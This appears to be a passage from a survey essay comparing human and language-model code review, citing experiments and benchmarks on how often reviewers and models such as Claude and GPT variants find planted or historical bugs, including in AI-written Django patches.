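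Haiku found the fault by working through an example, so reading code overlaps with judging results. But a reader can pick any inputs that might cause trouble, while an oracle judges only the calls made in a particular run.

Reading can also locate a fault. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a faulty program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted fault, as judged by other models. The programs were short, though, so there were few other places where the fault could have been.

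### What experiments with people measured

Code review began as formal inspection, with meetings and assigned roles. Today, a colleague usually reads the proposed change on a screen. In controlled experiments on human-written code, reviewers did better on small changes than on large ones.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which researchers asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code. One had four planted bugs, two had two each, and one had none. The engineers also saw the supposed author's rank and a note on whether that author had used AI, both varied at random.

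The note about AI did not change the engineers' ratings of the code or the number of comments they left. They did rate identical code lower when its author was described as junior. Some engineers may have overlooked the note, since only 28 of 238 written responses about code with an AI note mentioned AI. Almost all the engineers used AI to write code, so people less used to it might react differently.

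Butler and colleagues do not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments on code with bugs, so the researchers made at least one comment compulsory partway through. Those engineers may have missed the bugs or not bothered to write anything.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed parts of it to a language model. Reviewers looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer, or an extra 15 seconds on a piece of 25 lines. The length of their eye movements did not change, which suggests they read it no more closely, although many said they had. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not count how many the reviewers found.

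In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the revision as written by AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants, mostly master's students, chose between two repairs for a security fault. Language models had written both, but after the participants chose, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one. Some switched to that one, though most ignored the information. Overall, knowing that an AI wrote the code seems to affect how long people look at it more reliably than it affects their verdict.

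Programmers who used TiCoder without its questions did 40% of their tasks correctly. This is the closest figure to a success rate for people reading code, but these programmers could also run it.

### Language models looking for real bugs

The most informative test of language models as reviewers is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers traced 1,000 confirmed and fixed bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and people discovered the other half later.

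Each model could examine the change and the rest of the project but was not told that there was a bug. The table gives the share of bugs that appeared among each model's top five comments.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs discovered later | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.60 |
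| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.20 |

Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, the best Claude model five months earlier. It ran code in only 9.7% of its steps, so this result mostly reflects reading the code. It also found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The researchers chose the bugs so that people had caught exactly half, so this figure does not measure how good people are at reviewing.

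When the size of a change rose by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale), a model's odds of finding the bug fell by about 41%. The odds were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible from the changed lines alone.

That dependence on context probably reduces models' performance most in large private programs. They did up to 25.5% worse on 800 further bugs from two of a company's own repositories. In those repositories, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but that difference explained only a fifth of the drop.

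More computation improved performance, but how much it helped for the money depended on its use. Instructions that encouraged a model to explore further raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents instead of one raised it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in good results because its Copilot software ran the models in this test. But the bugs came from the projects' histories, which go back to 2015, so people must have written much of the code.

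### Comments that match no known fault

Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them described the known bug. The others could be false alarms or real bugs that nobody had recorded.

Other benchmarks count comments that match no known fault as errors. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that on one of them, CR-Bench, only about 5% of comments matched a known fault when the reviewing agents found a high share of the faults. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower than 95%, since Farrag found that many apparent false alarms concerned real faults.

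The share of faults found also varies widely between benchmarks. Individual tools found 20–32% on c-CRAB, and the best tool found 73–77% on Code Review Bench. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), no model found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers raised. Benchmarks based on human comments partly measure whether a model objects to the same things people do, including matters such as naming and style.

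All eight models in *SWE-PRBench* did worse when their prompts included more of the surrounding code. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will review a program better with the whole program in its prompt.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report an even steeper decline in performance on larger code changes. They gave each model a score from 0 to 1 that combined the share of faults it found with the share of its comments that were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.657 on changes of fewer than 10 lines and 0.043 on changes of more than 150.

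But the small changes were nearly all artificial, while the large ones came from real pull requests that fixed bugs. Kumar and colleagues treated the lines each fix changed as the places where a reviewer should object. If the models saw the fixed code, they may have been right not to object. The low score on large changes is therefore weak evidence that models can't review them.

### AI-written patches that pass the tests

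Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested models on 90 patches that AI agents had definitely written for reported issues in Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. An audit most needs to find faults like these, because the usual tests have already missed them.

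Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. They could read the whole project and write and run their own tests. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest settings.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
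|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.01 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches, while the models in Farrag's experiment accepted about 1% of faulty programs. Farrag's programs were short and came with a written requirement, but a Django patch changes a large existing program and has to resolve an issue a user reported.

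If one patch in six is wrong before review, a review by Opus 5.5 at high effort is a useful improvement for 12 cents, but roughly one in 11 of the patches it accepts would still be wrong.

At low effort, Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a verdict without recording any reasoning, and every such verdict was an acceptance. Shen and colleagues also had Opus 5.5 repeat its high-effort reviews of 20 patches, and each patch got the same verdict as before. A majority vote among such reviews would therefore add little, as with repeated questions to an oracle.

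Some of the accepted patches may not have been faulty in a way that mattered to the user. A language model checked 52 of the 55 wrong patches and judged that the reported issue clearly required the behaviour in the failing test for 6, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. No person checked these judgments, but they suggest that the models' true miss rate is lower than the table shows.

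Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has an AI review each change before it goes through. They would benefit from showing that such reviews work, so their conclusion that none of the settings is a strong safeguard is more credible than a favorable one would have been.

### Reports from organisations

Reports from companies and software projects show how much reviewing people do, but not what share of faults they find. Shen and colleagues cite data on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily spent 91% more time reviewing each pull request. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions studies of code repositories in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review.

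Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom said they required more evidence to approve AI-written changes than human-written ones. They were also more likely to want to reason through critical cases themselves and less likely to consider test coverage sufficient. These answers are self-reported, and Khojah and colleagues' eye tracking gives some reason to doubt that people read as carefully as they believe.

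An AI-generated review does not necessarily make a human reviewer more effective. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared how 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the generated reviews led developers to report more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones, and saved no time. The models were old, but the developers focused on whatever the generated review mentioned, which could also happen with a newer model.

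Yang and colleagues also describe a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close.

CodeRabbit, which sells automated code reviews, reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. The figure appears repeatedly in the online articles that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists. CodeRabbit benefits if people worry about AI-written code, and an issue raised in a review is not necessarily a fault.

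Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used data-transfer program, and does not sell a review tool. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), he said in February 2026 that curl had fixed more than 100 issues found by AI analysis tools, including some that older analysis software could not have checked for. He added that people still had to filter and assess the findings. These fixes are good evidence that models find real faults in heavily reviewed code, but they don't show how many faults the models missed.

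### Reading compared with evidence from test runs

Unlike these reviews, *ProDebug* (Brancas, Manquinho and Martins, 2026) compared reading with a method that uses recorded runs. It did so on 1,499 faulty programs that students had written in Prolog, the language for which Shapiro invented algorithmic debugging. In one program, a rule that should have built a list used round brackets, as in `(H,H,L1)`, which in Prolog makes a different structure.

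Brancas and colleagues compared three ways of ranking a program's rules by how likely they were to be faulty. In the first, a small language model read the program, the task description and the teacher's solution. The second ran the tests and gave higher scores to rules used more often in failing tests than in passing ones, using essentially the same formula that Enlighten starts from. The third made small changes to the rules and measured how the test results changed. The table gives the share of faults that each method ranked first.

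| Method | 229 short exercises | 1,270 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Model reading the code | 84.75% | 24.11% |
| Comparing failing and passing tests | 83.57% | 56.82% |
| Changing rules and rerunning tests | 70.95% | 45.08% |

Reading did as well as comparing tests on the exercises, which averaged only 2.9 rules. On the projects, which averaged 33.3 rules, comparing tests located more than twice as many faults as reading.

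The figures for the two methods that run tests seem to exclude programs on which the methods ran out of time. If those programs counted as failures, comparing tests would still locate about 52% of the faults in the projects. Changing rules ran out of time on 60% of them, so it would locate only about 18%, fewer than reading.

On longer programs, evidence from runs did better in this comparison, but the model had only about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the best current models. A larger model might do much better with 33 rules. But an auditor would not have a teacher's solution to give it. The test-based methods also needed a failing test to start from, and none of the three methods involved asking anyone whether an intermediate result was right.

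In *DePro*, Parvez, Imran and Pallab (2026) gave GPT-5 a faulty program along with a failing input and the expected result. This reduced the number of repair attempts by an average of 64% compared with giving it only the program and the task. All 13 programs tested had previously taken GPT-5 at least two attempts, so some of the improvement could have come from better luck the second time.

### Faults in the text and faults in the results

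Some faults are easier to find in the code, and others in what it returns. The table compares faults from the earlier examples.

| Fault | In the code | In recorded results |
|---|---|---|
| Discount starts above 100 instead of at 100 | Visible to a reader who knows the shop's rule | Visible only for an order of exactly 100 |
| Customer's typed name goes straight into a database command | Visible | Visible only if the name contains a command |
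| Mistake in a refund routine that never ran | Visible | Absent |
| Bun's missing call inside an assertion | Looks almost the same as the correct original | Visible if the record includes changes to stored data |
| Wrong winner in a coin game | The program's reasoning looks convincing | Visible to someone who applies the rules of the game |

Models are relatively good at recognising insecure code. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, each of the five models found about 70% of security faults, but only 13–25% of faults in a program's logic. Many security faults follow familiar patterns, such as a missing check on user input. Most of the examples in the experiment were also artificial and only a few lines long.

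Language models seem to leave many faults of this visible kind. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 pieces of code written by people and by three models. The models' code was simpler, but it had more unused parts, more leftover debugging code and more high-risk security weaknesses. These faults need not make the result of an ordinary run wrong, so an algorithmic debugger could miss them all. The models are now old, and newer ones may leave different faults.

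Some faults are hard to find by either method. Four of the five models that Kumar and colleagues tested found no performance faults, such as querying a database far more often than necessary. In *CR-Bench* (2026), none of the four reviewing agents found any memory faults. People usually find such faults only by measuring a running program, as with the memory that Bun failed to release.

Reading is least reliable when the text gives a convincing but wrong account of what the code does. Yang and colleagues found cases in which models relied on a misleading comment or description of a change. An oracle that sees only a call and its result avoids this problem, unless it takes the intended behaviour from the same misleading description.

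### A reader also has to know the intention

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested models on small functions that were wrong only because they broke a convention of a particular field. One function decided when an aircraft was due for maintenance. It should have required maintenance when either the flying hours or the number of flights reached a limit, but it waited until both had. A reader who doesn't know the convention may see nothing wrong with such a function.

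Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much the code revealed about the convention. A function that charged one flat tax rate was easier to recognise as wrong, because the arithmetic suggested that tax brackets were missing. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages are rough. An oracle that didn't know the rule would find the maintenance example just as difficult.

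The same problem affects the instructions that tell AI agents how to work on a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, three AI reviewers found 1.3–3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised about such files. They were best at detecting outdated instructions, which they could check against the project, and usually missed concerns that depended on knowledge the project's developers had never written down.

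For AI-written code, the prompt often already provides one record of the intention. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it. Seven of them treated it as a requirement, going back and forth between it and the code to check that they agreed. One prompt asked for a formula to convert Celsius to Kelvin, which is enough to judge the whole function. A prompt for a large program would rarely mention its helper routines, so a reader would still have to work out their purpose from the code that uses them.
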